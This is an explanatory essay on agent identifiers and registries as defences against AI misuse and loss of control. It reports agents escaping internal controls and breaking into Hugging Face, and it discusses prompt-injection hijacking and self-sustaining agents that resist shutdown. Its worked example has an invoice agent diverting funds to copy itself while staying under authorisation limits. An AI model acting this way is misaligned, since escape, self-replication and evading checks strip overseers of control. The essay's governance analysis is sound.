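# Whether Identifying AI Agents Helps Against Catastrophic Risks

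## What agent identifiers are and what they are supposed to prevent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as browsing websites, buying goods or running code, with little human direction. An agent identifier, or agent ID, is a unique label that leads to information about the agent and whoever is responsible for it. Agent IDs are usually compared to licence plates. A bystander learns almost nothing from a plate, but the police can look up its number in a registry and find the car's owner. An agent registry would similarly be a database, public or private, that links identifiers to the responsible people or organisations.

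Advocates of agent identifiers point out that someone who deals with an agent online often cannot find out which system it is, who runs it, or whom to contact when it goes wrong. Some expect identifiers to help mainly with scams, malfunctions and disputes over who pays. Others expect them to also help defend against agents that escape human control. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the identifiers are designed.

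### One label for each running copy

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out those details in *IDs for AI Systems*. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, led that paper and two others on the subject.

An agent's ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters that refers to one running copy of an AI system. The attributes are information relevant to that copy, such as who deploys it, how the underlying model performed in safety tests, what an auditor has certified, and which incidents it has caused. An ID can contain its attributes or link to them. "Agent identifier" can also refer to the string and attributes together, and the difference matters little.

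An instance is a running copy of an AI system, defined roughly by one user and one history of interaction. A single chat session with ChatGPT is one instance, and so is a single task that an agent is working through. If the user regenerates an answer, a new instance begins, since the two versions of the conversation can now develop differently.

Identifiers label sessions rather than models because copies of the same model behave differently. One has a user who wants scam letters, another has just read a web page on which an attacker planted instructions, and most are doing ordinary tasks such as shopping. An investigator who learns only that GPT-4 was involved knows about as much as an air-crash investigator who knows only that the aircraft was a Boeing 747. The air-crash investigator needs the tail number to find the maintenance and incident history of that particular aircraft.

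Existing labels do not reliably identify an individual agent across services. Many online services issue API tokens, strings that a program sends with each request, but a token identifies a user or a device and works only with the service that issued it. A bank could not use a hotel-booking site's token to recognize the same agent. A user account combines the activity of all of one person's agents. A request can also include the name of the AI system, but any attacker can enter the same name.

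Unlike aircraft, an agent can split into versions, clone itself or merge with another agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want a scheme that tracks this genealogy, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Their proposal came from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulatory bodies. (Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.) Chan and colleagues suggest giving each new branch its own identifier with a link back to its ancestor. If one agent launched a hundred sub-agents to run a hundred personalised propaganda campaigns, catching one sub-agent would then lead to the parent. Chan and colleagues concede that a user can break the chain by manually copying the contents of an old session into a new one.

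The obvious candidate to issue identifiers is the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because it can usually see each new instance start. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, such as a customer or a firm that uses it to process invoices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for checking who the principal is and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions.

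The link between an agent and its principal need not be public. In the scheme that Hadfield and her co-authors describe, the principal signs up with a third-party registry and the agent shows only a pseudonymous code. A shop could ignore the code, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent has authority to do. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it only under due process of law, if the agent had caused harm.

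Identifying agents is easiest when a company hosts them. A person who runs an agent on their own machine has no deployer, and Chan and colleagues left the practical details of that case to future work. The case matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

### When to believe an identifier

Suppose a bank receives a transfer order from an agent with an ID from a well-known AI company. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the bank can rely on the ID. An attacker can target each of the first three.

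1. The ID reached the bank exactly as its author created it. Tampering defeats this: an attacker changes the ID on the way, perhaps to remove a record of past incidents.
2. The author named in the ID really is its author. ID spoofing defeats this: an attacker writes an ID of his own and puts the AI company's name to it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it. Instance spoofing defeats this: an attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for his own agent, much as a car thief might bolt on the plates of another car.
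4. The bank trusts the author.

An ID system is verifiable, in their terms, if it withstands tampering, ID spoofing and instance spoofing. Existing tools could help with each. The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic guards against tampering, and a digital signature guards against ID spoofing when a trusted third party vouches for the signer's key. For instance spoofing, they suggest borrowing from standards that cryptographically tie a statement about origin to a photograph or document, so that an ID would be tied to the particular outputs of an instance. They offer these tools as illustrations and warn that weaknesses in them may call for new ones.

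Cryptography does not help meet the fourth condition, which the paper sets aside. A careless or dishonest issuer can still produce a valid signature. Even an honest issuer can attach the wrong facts. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the model and its tests. The four conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an ID.

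A dispute in Estonia shows the problem with a scheme that neglects the third condition. The government has drafted a bill that would let people use a central database to register a code for an agent that acts for them. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, objected that registration alone "gives us nothing" unless the agent also gets a means of authentication as strong as the national ID card, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. His objection has merit because the database can show whom a code belongs to, but not whether the program presenting it is that person's agent.

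### Trace, stop, refuse, deter

An identifier labels an agent without changing its training or instructions, so the agent can still do everything it could do before. Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to training a driver, and identifiers to traffic lights and speed cameras, which are outside the vehicle. Any benefit therefore comes from how other people use the label, which they might do in four ways.

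They might trace the agent for attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which responsible party, caused an event. Tracing works only if the service where the event took place recorded the identifier, as a telephone company might for every call an agent places, and the deployer or registry has a record of who is responsible for the agent.

Agent identifiers might help stop a misbehaving agent. A service that notices the misbehavior can block the agent, but the agent can still misbehave on other services. With an identifier, the service can tell the deployer which instance to shut down. This only works if the deployer responds and controls the computers on which the agent runs.

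A service might also refuse to deal with the agent at all. Refusal depends on gatekeepers, which are services that an agent needs and that can turn it away before any harm occurs, such as cloud providers, banks, telephone companies and firms that synthesise DNA. A gatekeeper can fairly easily turn away an agent whose record looks bad. Turning away an agent that shows no identifier is harder, because it may pass for a human customer, so the gatekeeper needs some way to tell people from machines. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements when the stakes are higher, with services asking for more than an ID when an agent tries to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

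Identity is also different from permission. A bank may know whose agent it is dealing with and still not know whether the owner authorised a particular transfer. Evin McMullen makes this point in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen runs an identity company and so has an interest in the subject, but the distinction holds regardless.

Finally, identifiers can deter the people behind agents. Someone who expects the authorities to trace a fraud may not attempt it, and a company that expects to be blamed for its agents' actions may watch them more closely. This deterrence depends on how well agents can be traced, and it works only on people who care about the consequences.

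All four uses work only if other people take part. An agent ID is useless to a service that cannot recognise it, as the 2025 paper observes, but a tool that lets a user interrupt an agent or undo its actions is useful even if nobody else adopts it.

### Three ways it could go catastrophically wrong

Ordinary misuse covers fraud, spam, malfunction and consumer harm, where losses are limited and money can mostly compensate for them. Catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, is too large or irreversible for compensation to remedy. A very large bank fraud can still count as ordinary misuse, because a court can order repayment. The worked scenarios in *IDs for AI Systems*, including a malfunctioning agent that spams discussion forums and a ring of scam callers, are all ordinary misuse. Hadfield and her co-authors are also concerned with worse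 harms, most of which are covered by three cases.

In one scenario, an agent escapes its limits while still running on its developer's or deployer's computers. This has already happened on a modest scale. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* recounts that in July 2026 agents at OpenAI got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That was far from a catastrophe, but the worry is what a more capable agent might do in the same position. In this scenario, a company is responsible for the agent and can in principle turn the machines off.

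A self-sustaining agent, which some authors call "self-sovereign", would hold its own copy of the model, pay for its own computing and have no controlling owner. Hadfield and colleagues imagine AIs without a human principal that run on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection. An escaped agent might become self-sustaining if it managed to copy itself elsewhere. Any registry entry for it might then lead to a company that no longer had any power over it.

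People may also direct agents to cause mass harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that agents as capable as human scientists could help non-expert groups design biological or chemical weapons. An agent could do this without malfunctioning or disobeying anyone, and the people directing it would have every reason to hide.

The four functions apply differently to each case, and most of the disagreement about identifiers is over how to answer the questions in this table.

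| | Trace | Stop | Refuse | Deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent | Does the agent's identifier go with it when it leaves its limits? | Does the company hear of the escape sooner? | Do outside services ask an agent for an identifier before it gets in? | Do developers contain agents better if escapes lead back to them? |
| Self-sustaining agent | Is there still a responsible party to find? | Who controls the computers that it rents? | Can it buy computing and move money without an identifier? | Whom would the threat reach? |
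| Mass harm directed by people | Does the trail lead to the culprit, or to a borrowed identity? | Does anyone notice in time? | Do the suppliers that matter check? | Does the prospect of exposure move someone who is ready to kill? |

### Identification in late 2026

None of this was in general use by the end of 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that it was too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would prove effective or practical at scale, and in August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues still found the infrastructure lacking. No government appears to require agents in general to carry an identifier. The closest to a mandatory scheme is in the United Arab Emirates, where, according to McMullen, every federal government AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions. Estonia's cabinet approved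 its bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), but the minister responsible had told ERR News that registration would not be mandatory. Chinese rules that take effect in March 2027 encourage the use of a national digital identity system to verify agents, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. New York's compulsory registration, due by 1 January 2027, applies to large AI developers and not to their agents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

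## The view that identification serves ordinary accountability and should be limited to it

On one view, agent identifiers help with the everyday problems that agents cause but do little against catastrophes, so any identification scheme should stay small. No single author has made this case in full. Most of its parts are limits that proponents of identifiers concede, and the rest come from critics of particular schemes or people worried about privacy. The argument is that identification works against ordinary misuse because of the kind of people who commit it, whereas dangerous actors are a different kind of people or not people at all. A further objection is that a system wide enough to catch them would burden everyone else too much.

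### Operators who can be found and made to pay

Suppose an agent books a trip that goes well over its user's budget, or buys something the user told it not to buy. Someone has to bear the loss. Sorting out who is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents in the first place, according to the digital-identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

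Identification is useful for ordinary accountability because the operator is typically a company or an account holder that a bank or court can reach. The operator also wants to keep using the services where the trouble happened, so the threat of being cut off gives it some incentive to behave well. And the loss is usually small enough for someone to compensate.

The same facts make strangers more willing to deal with an agent. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers get into a stranger's car partly because the company has checked who the driver is. The person an identifier leads to may not be solely to blame. If an employee's agent does damage, the employee may share responsibility with the manager who reviewed its work and with their employer. An identifier that leads to any of them is a useful starting point.

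In one of two scenarios in the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, a user runs an agent that recommends films and products across many websites. The agent starts to malfunction, perhaps by chance or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read. It spams discussion forums, overloads some services with malformed requests and tries to hijack other agents. Because the agent has the same identifier on every site, the deployer receives several complaints about the same instance and can investigate, shut it down and tell the user.

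Chan and colleagues admit that the damage in this example may be small. An attentive user could also switch the agent off. The identifier is a backup for users who run many agents in the background and rarely check them.

In the other scenario, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent launches sub-agents, possibly with several AI companies, and has each one place calls through a telephone service. The service receives each sub-agent's identifier, which names the deployer and links to the identifier of the agent that launched it. The service then includes the sub-agent's identifier in the log entry for each call, known as a call detail record.

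Some of the victims complain to the telephone service, which tells the police. The police take the identifiers from the call records and go to the deployers, with a warrant if they need the deployers' own logs. The links from each sub-agent lead to the same parent, so the police can trace the scattered calls, made through different AI companies, to one agent and one user.

Without identifiers, the police could still ask the telephone service for the internet addresses behind the calls, if it had recorded them, and then ask internet providers who was using those addresses. That takes more time and may need another warrant. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that identifiers would save investigators time in this case, but not necessarily make possible anything that was impossible before. Saving time matters while a scammer is still making calls. But the identifiers help only if the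 sub-agents hand them over, and a scammer could choose a deployer that issues none or run the agents himself. Telephone services could respond by requiring an identifier before they connect an agent.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, applies the same logic to shopping and other online services. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced it the next month. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, keep a registry of trusted agents. According to the *AI AGENT Act* summary (2026) from Warner's office, agents would be guaranteed access to certain large online platforms, and in return they would have to protect users' data and act in their users' interest. Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that providers would have to register an agent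 before it could represent a user, and that the agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did.

Under this bill, operators register to get access they want. A provider that cheats could lose that access and face penalties, possibly counted per user, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner's office does not list escaped agents or weapons among the bill's concerns, and Goodman describes the bill as consumer protection for online commerce. People who want identification limited to ordinary accountability would want little added to the bill's scope.

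### Caller identification as a test

The United States has tried something similar on its telephone network. A system called STIR/SHAKEN, named after the technical standards behind it, is meant to stop callers from displaying a number that is not theirs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, mandated the system in 2020 and gave large carriers until the end of June 2021 to comply.

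When someone places a call, their telephone company attaches a token containing the calling number, the company's name and digital signature, and a grade of A, B or C. The grade shows how much the company claims to know about the customer's identity and right to use the number, and a company that gives an A vouches for both. The receiving company checks the token with a public key and can use the result when deciding which calls to block or label. To sign calls, a company needs a certificate, which it can get only with the approval of an industry body that can also withdraw it. The FCC describes this system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules.

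The parallel with agents is close. The telephone company corresponds to the deployer, the signature makes the identifier verifiable, and the grade is an attribute like a safety certificate. Scam callers are also the kind of ordinary wrongdoer that identifiers are supposed to work against.

In August 2026, five years after the deadline, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). This was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 44.5% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). The company sells software for signing calls and preventing robocalls, and its numbers come from the hundreds of telephone companies that use it.

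Part of the shortfall is technical, because a token cannot cross the older, non-internet parts of the telephone network. According to figures from the telecoms company TNS in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged with one another in 2025, against 17.5% for traffic between smaller carriers. Part of the shortfall may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some companies were routing calls over old equipment to remove their own signatures.

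The system's effect on robocalls is less clear. TransNexus classed 3.2% of all calls as robocalls in August 2026, down from 3.5% in July, but two months of data on their share of calls cannot show whether the mandate reduced them. Robocalls continue, and the FCC wrote in May 2026 that "many bad actor providers remain". It was still proposing to close loopholes in the signing requirement and to set stricter standards for an A.

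The grades carry some information. In August, 1.6% of the calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those with a C. But an A is still weak evidence that an individual call is legitimate, because the worst companies give an A to most of their calls. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The FCC cites a figure of 89.4% for the ten most prolific sources of robocalls. TNS (2026) also reports less assurance that a call with an A is legitimate.

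One explanation is that the carriers that grade callers also charge them. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that carriers earn money for the volume of their traffic, whatever its quality. Numeracle has its own services to sell, but the incentive is real, and AI deployers that charge by usage would have it too.

Tracing seems to have worked better than refusal. Industry investigators trace suspicious calls to their source, partly by using the signatures. A consumer group told the FCC that these investigators had repeatedly traced scam robocalls to a company called SK Teleco and notified the other companies along the route, which went on carrying its calls. The firm ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. So the industry often knows who the culprits are, but some of its members keep doing business with them.

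This record should lower expectations for the first step of the argument. STIR/SHAKEN comes fairly close to being verifiable, but its weak point is the trustworthiness of issuers, a condition that Chan and colleagues set aside in 2024. Identification might work better for agents, since their traffic doesn't have to cross copper wires. If a few large companies came to host most agents, regulators would have far fewer issuers to watch than the 10,872 telephone companies in the FCC's robocall database. The FCC has concluded that it should vet issuers more strictly, and it argues that this is more practical than imposing equally strict checks on customers, who have some 471 million telephone lines and subscriptions.

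The record's implications for catastrophic risk are less clear. If ordinary scammers can get an A, a well-funded group with worse intentions presumably can too. But telephone companies tolerated SK Teleco when the harm was fraud and nuisance, and they might have cut it off within the hour if they had expected deaths.

### Why dangerous actors might be different

The simplest objection to using identifiers against catastrophes is that the people one most wants to identify will not sign up. A commenter on the article by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu complained that registries assume agents will volunteer their credentials. Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital raises the same worry in *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for senior managers. He expects that many agents will not identify themselves. Some work inside a person's own browser or phone app, so a service may receive the same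 cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person.

Loosemore wants services to check an agent's credentials when it has any. For consequential actions, he also wants safeguards that apply to everyone, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These protect a service when it cannot tell who is acting. Being able to undo an action would not help against a pandemic, but a limit on what any customer can order would, and it does not need a registry.

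The objection is strong when the dangerous actor is a terrorist, who has every reason to hide. It is much weaker when the actor is an escaped agent, because the agent's developer or deployer would already have registered it for ordinary commercial reasons. The agent might still not show its identifier to the systems it broke into.

Registered identifiers can also benefit people they were not issued to. Chan and colleagues concede that a user could lend his identifier to someone else, or use it himself and pass on what he obtained, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. The risk that a borrower could ruin the lender's reputation discourages lending. Passing on goods is hard to track or prevent, and Chan and colleagues leave open how likely and how damaging it would be.

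Identification deters people who plan to use their identifier again. Someone preparing a single irreversible act does not care about his standing with a cloud provider the following month, and someone using a stolen identifier does not care about the victim's standing. Failures also matter more when the possible harm is catastrophic. A bank can write off the loss if one borrowed identifier in a hundred gets past its checks, but if the same share gets through to a supplier of something that can kill thousands of people, the checks may have achieved very little. A check that stops most attempts still reduces the risk, and it may stop all of the less competent ones.

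Some agents have no deployer to issue an identifier because people run them at home on open-weight models. Even when an agent uses hosted models, the deployers can be unable to see all of it. Chan and colleagues describe a user who connects two hosted instances to a third system of his own, which combines their outputs. Each deployer can see its own instance, but neither can see the combined agent.

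One proposal for agents that people run at home is a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates behind secure web connections. This would keep hobbyists from being locked out of services that require identifiers. It would do little to defend against dangerous people, though, because Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a website, not who the applicant is. Checking identities would make an automated service for agents harder to use.

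The last argument for leaving catastrophes out is that the law already assigns responsibility. Another commenter on the Hadfield article pointed to Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, which places a provider's legal duties on any company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model therefore cannot always shift responsibility to the model's developer. The Act does not define "agent", but agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system, according to Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

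This is the weakest of the four arguments. The commenter conceded that the article covers only high-risk systems and does not help one agent identify another. The duties are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but companies asked for more time (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes*, 2026), and the EU then moved them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). There is also a gap when several agents interact and no single output is harmful. The EU's code of practice acknowledges that risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on whether model providers bear any responsibility (*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*).

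Article 25 determines which kind of company has the duties. An investigator who knows that the provider is responsible still has to find out which company that is, and an identifier helps with this. Existing law and identifiers therefore complement each other, and the argument from law gives no reason to limit identification to ordinary misuse.

### What a wider system would cost

An identification scheme aimed at ordinary misuse can tolerate gaps. If a bank asks for identifiers only on large transfers, some fraud may move elsewhere, but the remaining losses are bearable. Gaps are the main concern in a scheme aimed at catastrophe, because a dangerous agent would go where no identifier is required. Such a scheme would therefore tend to cover more services and collect more information about the people behind agents. It would also have to be stricter with anyone who shows no identifier. Most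 of the drawbacks described below exist in a small scheme too, and they grow with each of these steps.

Privacy is the most obvious reason to limit identification. An identifier need not contain a name, but Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activities, which an incident report might list, can be enough to work out who its user is. A deployer may also keep a database linking identifiers to user accounts, which attackers could steal or an overreaching government could demand. Once identifiers exist, there will be pressure to attach more information to them. If a user copies a conversation by hand to hide the link between two agents, the deployer might have to compare the contents of different sessions to find out that both agents belong to that user. Chan and colleagues consider such comparisons appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

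Using an agent also reveals more about a person than browsing the web does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A list of the airline websites she visited would show none of that. Flanagan particularly fears an identifier that lets different services connect one person's activities. Internet engineers have worked for years to limit tracking people from one website to another, and a common agent identifier could make such tracking easier again. Hadfield and colleagues propose pseudonymous codes to prevent this, but they too concede that identifiers may expose sensitive information, especially if central registries hold the data.

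Flanagan also points out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. That may be all a hotel needs to accept a booking. An investigator trying to find the person behind an attack would need to know who gave the permission, so a scheme aimed at catastrophes would have to give up some of this privacy or store that information where investigators can get it.

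Checking what an agent is doing is more intrusive still. In another of the scenarios from 2024, an auditor has to read an agent's whole history of interactions to certify that nobody has hijacked it. Leathern argues in *Rob's Notes 23* that verifying any agent's behaviour requires deep inspection, which can wipe out privacy unless both mathematical guarantees and legal oversight constrain it. Researchers are working on audits that preserve privacy, so these checks may become less intrusive. For now, the loss of privacy is a good reason to reserve them for a few dangerous activities.

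Identifiers also make it easier for outsiders to track and influence agents. Just as companies use cookies to follow people around the web, a service could record the identifiers it encounters and learn a good deal about the user of a long-running agent. An advertiser might then try to steer that agent towards its products, or a political campaign might try to influence the user's vote. Governments could impose rules on particular agents. Chan and colleagues raise all of these possibilities, and add that scoring systems could unfairly deny service to users with a trait that happens to correlate with fraud. They do not estimate how likely any of this is.

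A user who dislikes the risks may find it hard to opt out. If agents with identifiers come to prefer dealing with one another, much business could move into a channel closed to agents without them. Identification would then be compulsory in practice, even if no law required it.

Whoever runs the registry also gains power. Goodman doubts that the FTC is independent enough for the role that Warner's bill gives it, and singles out registration as a provision that may assume too much independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies. Warner's office wants the FTC to be able to quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust, but a politicised agency might use the same power against an agent that had merely annoyed the government. Under a narrow bill, this would threaten products such as shopping assistants.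 If every agent needed a registration to reach a bank or a cloud provider, the threat would extend to much more of economic life.

Identifiers can also lead to the wrong person being blamed. Where spoofing is easy, an attacker can send spam or carry out a cyberattack in somebody else's name, and the victim may lack the money or expertise to show that the system is at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an identifier should probably never be the sole or conclusive evidence, and that anyone who looks up a compromised identifier should be able to see that it is compromised. False accusations do more harm when the alleged act is more serious, from a lost account for spam to a possible armed raid for an attempted biological attack. Investigators of such an attack would also be under great pressure to act on the first name they found.

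Identification would also burden people who use no agents. Hadfield and colleagues accept that identity checks create friction for people who must prove that they are not agents. Chan and colleagues discussed using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behavioural checks that websites use to screen out software. A visitor who failed would have to show an agent identifier or accept restricted service. Some people would fail too, and they would have no agent identifier to show. Software has also become steadily better at passing such tests, so Chan and colleagues saw them as an interim measure until people had reliable ways to prove that they are human. People would then have to show credentials too.

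Finally, a registry might make people feel safer than they are. Users can misinterpret an identifier, since even experts struggle to judge how far a model's test results apply outside the test. A valid signature can also make a bad customer look trustworthy, as A grades did for robocallers. The worry for catastrophic risk is that a government with a working registry would think it had dealt with rogue agents, or that a developer would spend less on containing them. No evidence shows that this would happen, and identifiers might instead deter developers from being careless.

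None of these drawbacks rules out a wider system. Such a system is fairly certain to reduce privacy and add friction, though how much depends on its design. Manipulation, political abuse and complacency are plausible but speculative. Even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe could outweigh all these drawbacks, so the argument from them depends heavily on the earlier claim that identifiers would barely reduce that chance. If that claim is wrong, most of the drawbacks become reasons to design the system carefully.

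### Limited for now, or limited on principle

Chan and colleagues recommend something much like the narrow scheme. They call for "limited experimentation" and think universal requirements may not be warranted. Deployers could begin with an identifier made of two strings, one for the system and one for the instance.

Services would experiment at the same time. Those that handle large payments are an obvious place to start, as are those that connect agents with people, such as telephone, messaging and crowdwork platforms. Chan and colleagues want more research on what information an identifier should contain, how others should use it, how to limit the damage when verification fails and what the wider social effects would be.

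They should not be counted as opponents of a broader system. They consider identifiers worthwhile where an agent could have a large impact on the world, which does not exclude the worst impacts. They would start with services that contact people partly because an agent that can persuade humans to act for it could have much more effect. They are cautious because the costs and benefits were uncertain in 2024, and they would be less cautious if the experiments went well. Someone who holds the narrow view on principle would oppose expansion even then, and would have to argue that dangerous actors can always get around the system.

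## The view that identification is a core defence against rogue agents

Other advocates of identifiers think that agents outside human control are a main reason to build an identification system. They argue that such an agent can do little without dealing with banks, cloud providers and other businesses, which could refuse to serve it or report it if they knew what it was, even though the label itself would not restrain it. Hadfield and colleagues have published a design for such a system. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, goes further in *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and wants identifiers even for agents that nobody owns.

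### When nobody knows whose agents they are

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it may be harder to find out who is responsible for later attacks. A malicious person might deploy the agents and hide having done so, or the agents might have no human principal. In either case, the victims would have no one to hold responsible.

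Identifiers would help in different ways in these two cases. If someone is hiding behind the agents, investigators need a record that leads to that person. If no one is, identifiers can at most make an agent stand out because it cannot show one. The design from the August workshop is mainly for finding the person behind the agents.

### From registration to disclosure

The workshop calls the pseudonymous code that an agent gets from a third-party registry a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. The registry need not be a government body. In digital identity, "pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different code for the same user, so two shops could not compare codes to discover that they had served the same agent. The registry could still link the two codes to that agent.

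The registry also holds an "agent profile". Its contents would vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues want certain items to become standard:

- a "bill of materials", which lists the AI models that the agent uses, the evaluations of them and the company that provides the agent
- the principal, meaning the legal person on whose behalf the agent ultimately acts
- the agent's authorisation, meaning what it may do and who approved that
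- further details that depend on the setting, such as a general description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

The authorisation is probably the most useful item against a rogue agent, because a stranger can compare the agent's behaviour with it. The description of the agent's aims is much less useful, because it was written by whoever registered the agent, and an agent that later acquired a different aim would have no reason to update it.

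A business does not have to check any of this. If it does query the profile, it may need the agent's permission, but a bank could treat a refusal as a reason to turn the agent down.

The neutral party that holds sensitive data in escrow would also keep the link between each PPID and its principal. Releasing that link only after harm, and only under due process, protects ordinary users well. This rule is less suited to loss of control, because the best time to investigate an agent that is acting strangely is before it has harmed anyone.

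Copying and merging agents complicate identification. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to track agents' authorisations as well as their ancestry, but they do not specify how. An exact copy may carry the same secret key as the original, so both can present the same code. The registry might detect the same code in use in two places at once, as police might notice one licence plate in two distant cities. A merged agent could have two principals who approved different things. A cautious rule would allow it to do only what both had approved.

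Hadfield and colleagues think all this could begin without new legislation, because existing and proposed standards already cover verifiable claims about an agent, narrow and revocable permissions, and durable records of what it did. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no technical standard covers the full life cycle of delegation. This gap matters when an agent launches sub-agents that launch others, as happens in a swarm.

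A registry would also not show how often a company's agents misbehave. The workshop proposed "model deployment cards", quarterly reports that AI companies might publish. These could include how often agents tried to escape, signs that agents were colluding, and how many employees have access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). If one company started publishing them, social pressure might lead others to follow. However, companies would be reporting on themselves, and those with the most escape attempts would have the most reason not to publish.

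### One transfer, followed through

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its invoices, and the agent begins to gather money for copies of itself. It orders the manufacturer's bank to send $400,000 to a company the manufacturer has never paid.

The agent shows its code, and the bank confirms with the registry that the code exists. The bank already knew whose account it was, so all it has learned so far is that an agent gave the order. Because the sum is large, the bank also checks what the agent is authorised to do, and finds that it may pay established suppliers up to $20,000 per invoice. The bank holds the transfer and calls the manufacturer, which discovers, without any tracing or court action, that something is wrong with its agent.

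A more careful agent would stay within its limits. It might add a fake supplier to the manufacturer's books and send it twenty payments of $20,000, each of which would pass the check. The manufacturer would notice the loss weeks later and go to the police.

With a court order, the police get the escrowed records, which list the other codes the registry issued for the agent and who received them. One recipient is a second bank, where the police find an account that the agent opened. The registry also lists two copies descended from the agent. The second bank freezes the account, a step for which Hadfield and colleagues want established procedures. If the agent has already spent the money on computing, the freeze recovers nothing, but the police still know about the copies.

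The system fails if the agent never shows a code. People who let an agent act for them today often give it their own credentials and PIN. In *AI agents need collars, not passports*, Mõtsküla complains that this happens in Estonia. With those credentials, the agent's payment would look to the bank like an ordinary customer's. The police would have no codes to follow, and the copies would be missing from the registry unless the agent had registered them. Hadfield and colleagues also concede that an agent shut out of the banks might turn to cryptocurrency.

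### Agents that nobody owns

The manufacturer in this example could still switch its agent off, but Ball is concerned with agents that nobody can switch off. He points out that the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. He expects that agents will eventually spread their weights over many places, and that cutting the power will then no longer work.

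Ball takes the idea from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes such agents as a near-term possibility. Such an agent decides for itself what to do, buys what it needs to run, moves between computing providers and adapts to changing conditions. He thinks the best current systems may already have the necessary abilities.

Ball argues that self-sustaining agents are inevitable, whatever the law is. Companies will keep developing some of the necessary abilities because they make agents commercially useful. An agent with a long-term objective has reason to protect its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. If one company trains its models to behave well, other companies' models may still behave badly. Some people, a few of them well funded, have also told Ball that they intend to release self-sustaining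 agents. If they mean it and are competent, that alone would make his prediction come true.

There are partial precedents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. The hardware can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them. But a human principal usually still holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the profit. The paper examines what happens to such agents when the principal dies, which is another way an agent can be left without an owner.

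"Inevitable" is still too strong. One reader replied to Ball that people at AI companies call the outcome inevitable and say they can stop only if someone makes them. But the case for identifiers requires only a fair chance that self-sustaining agents will appear.

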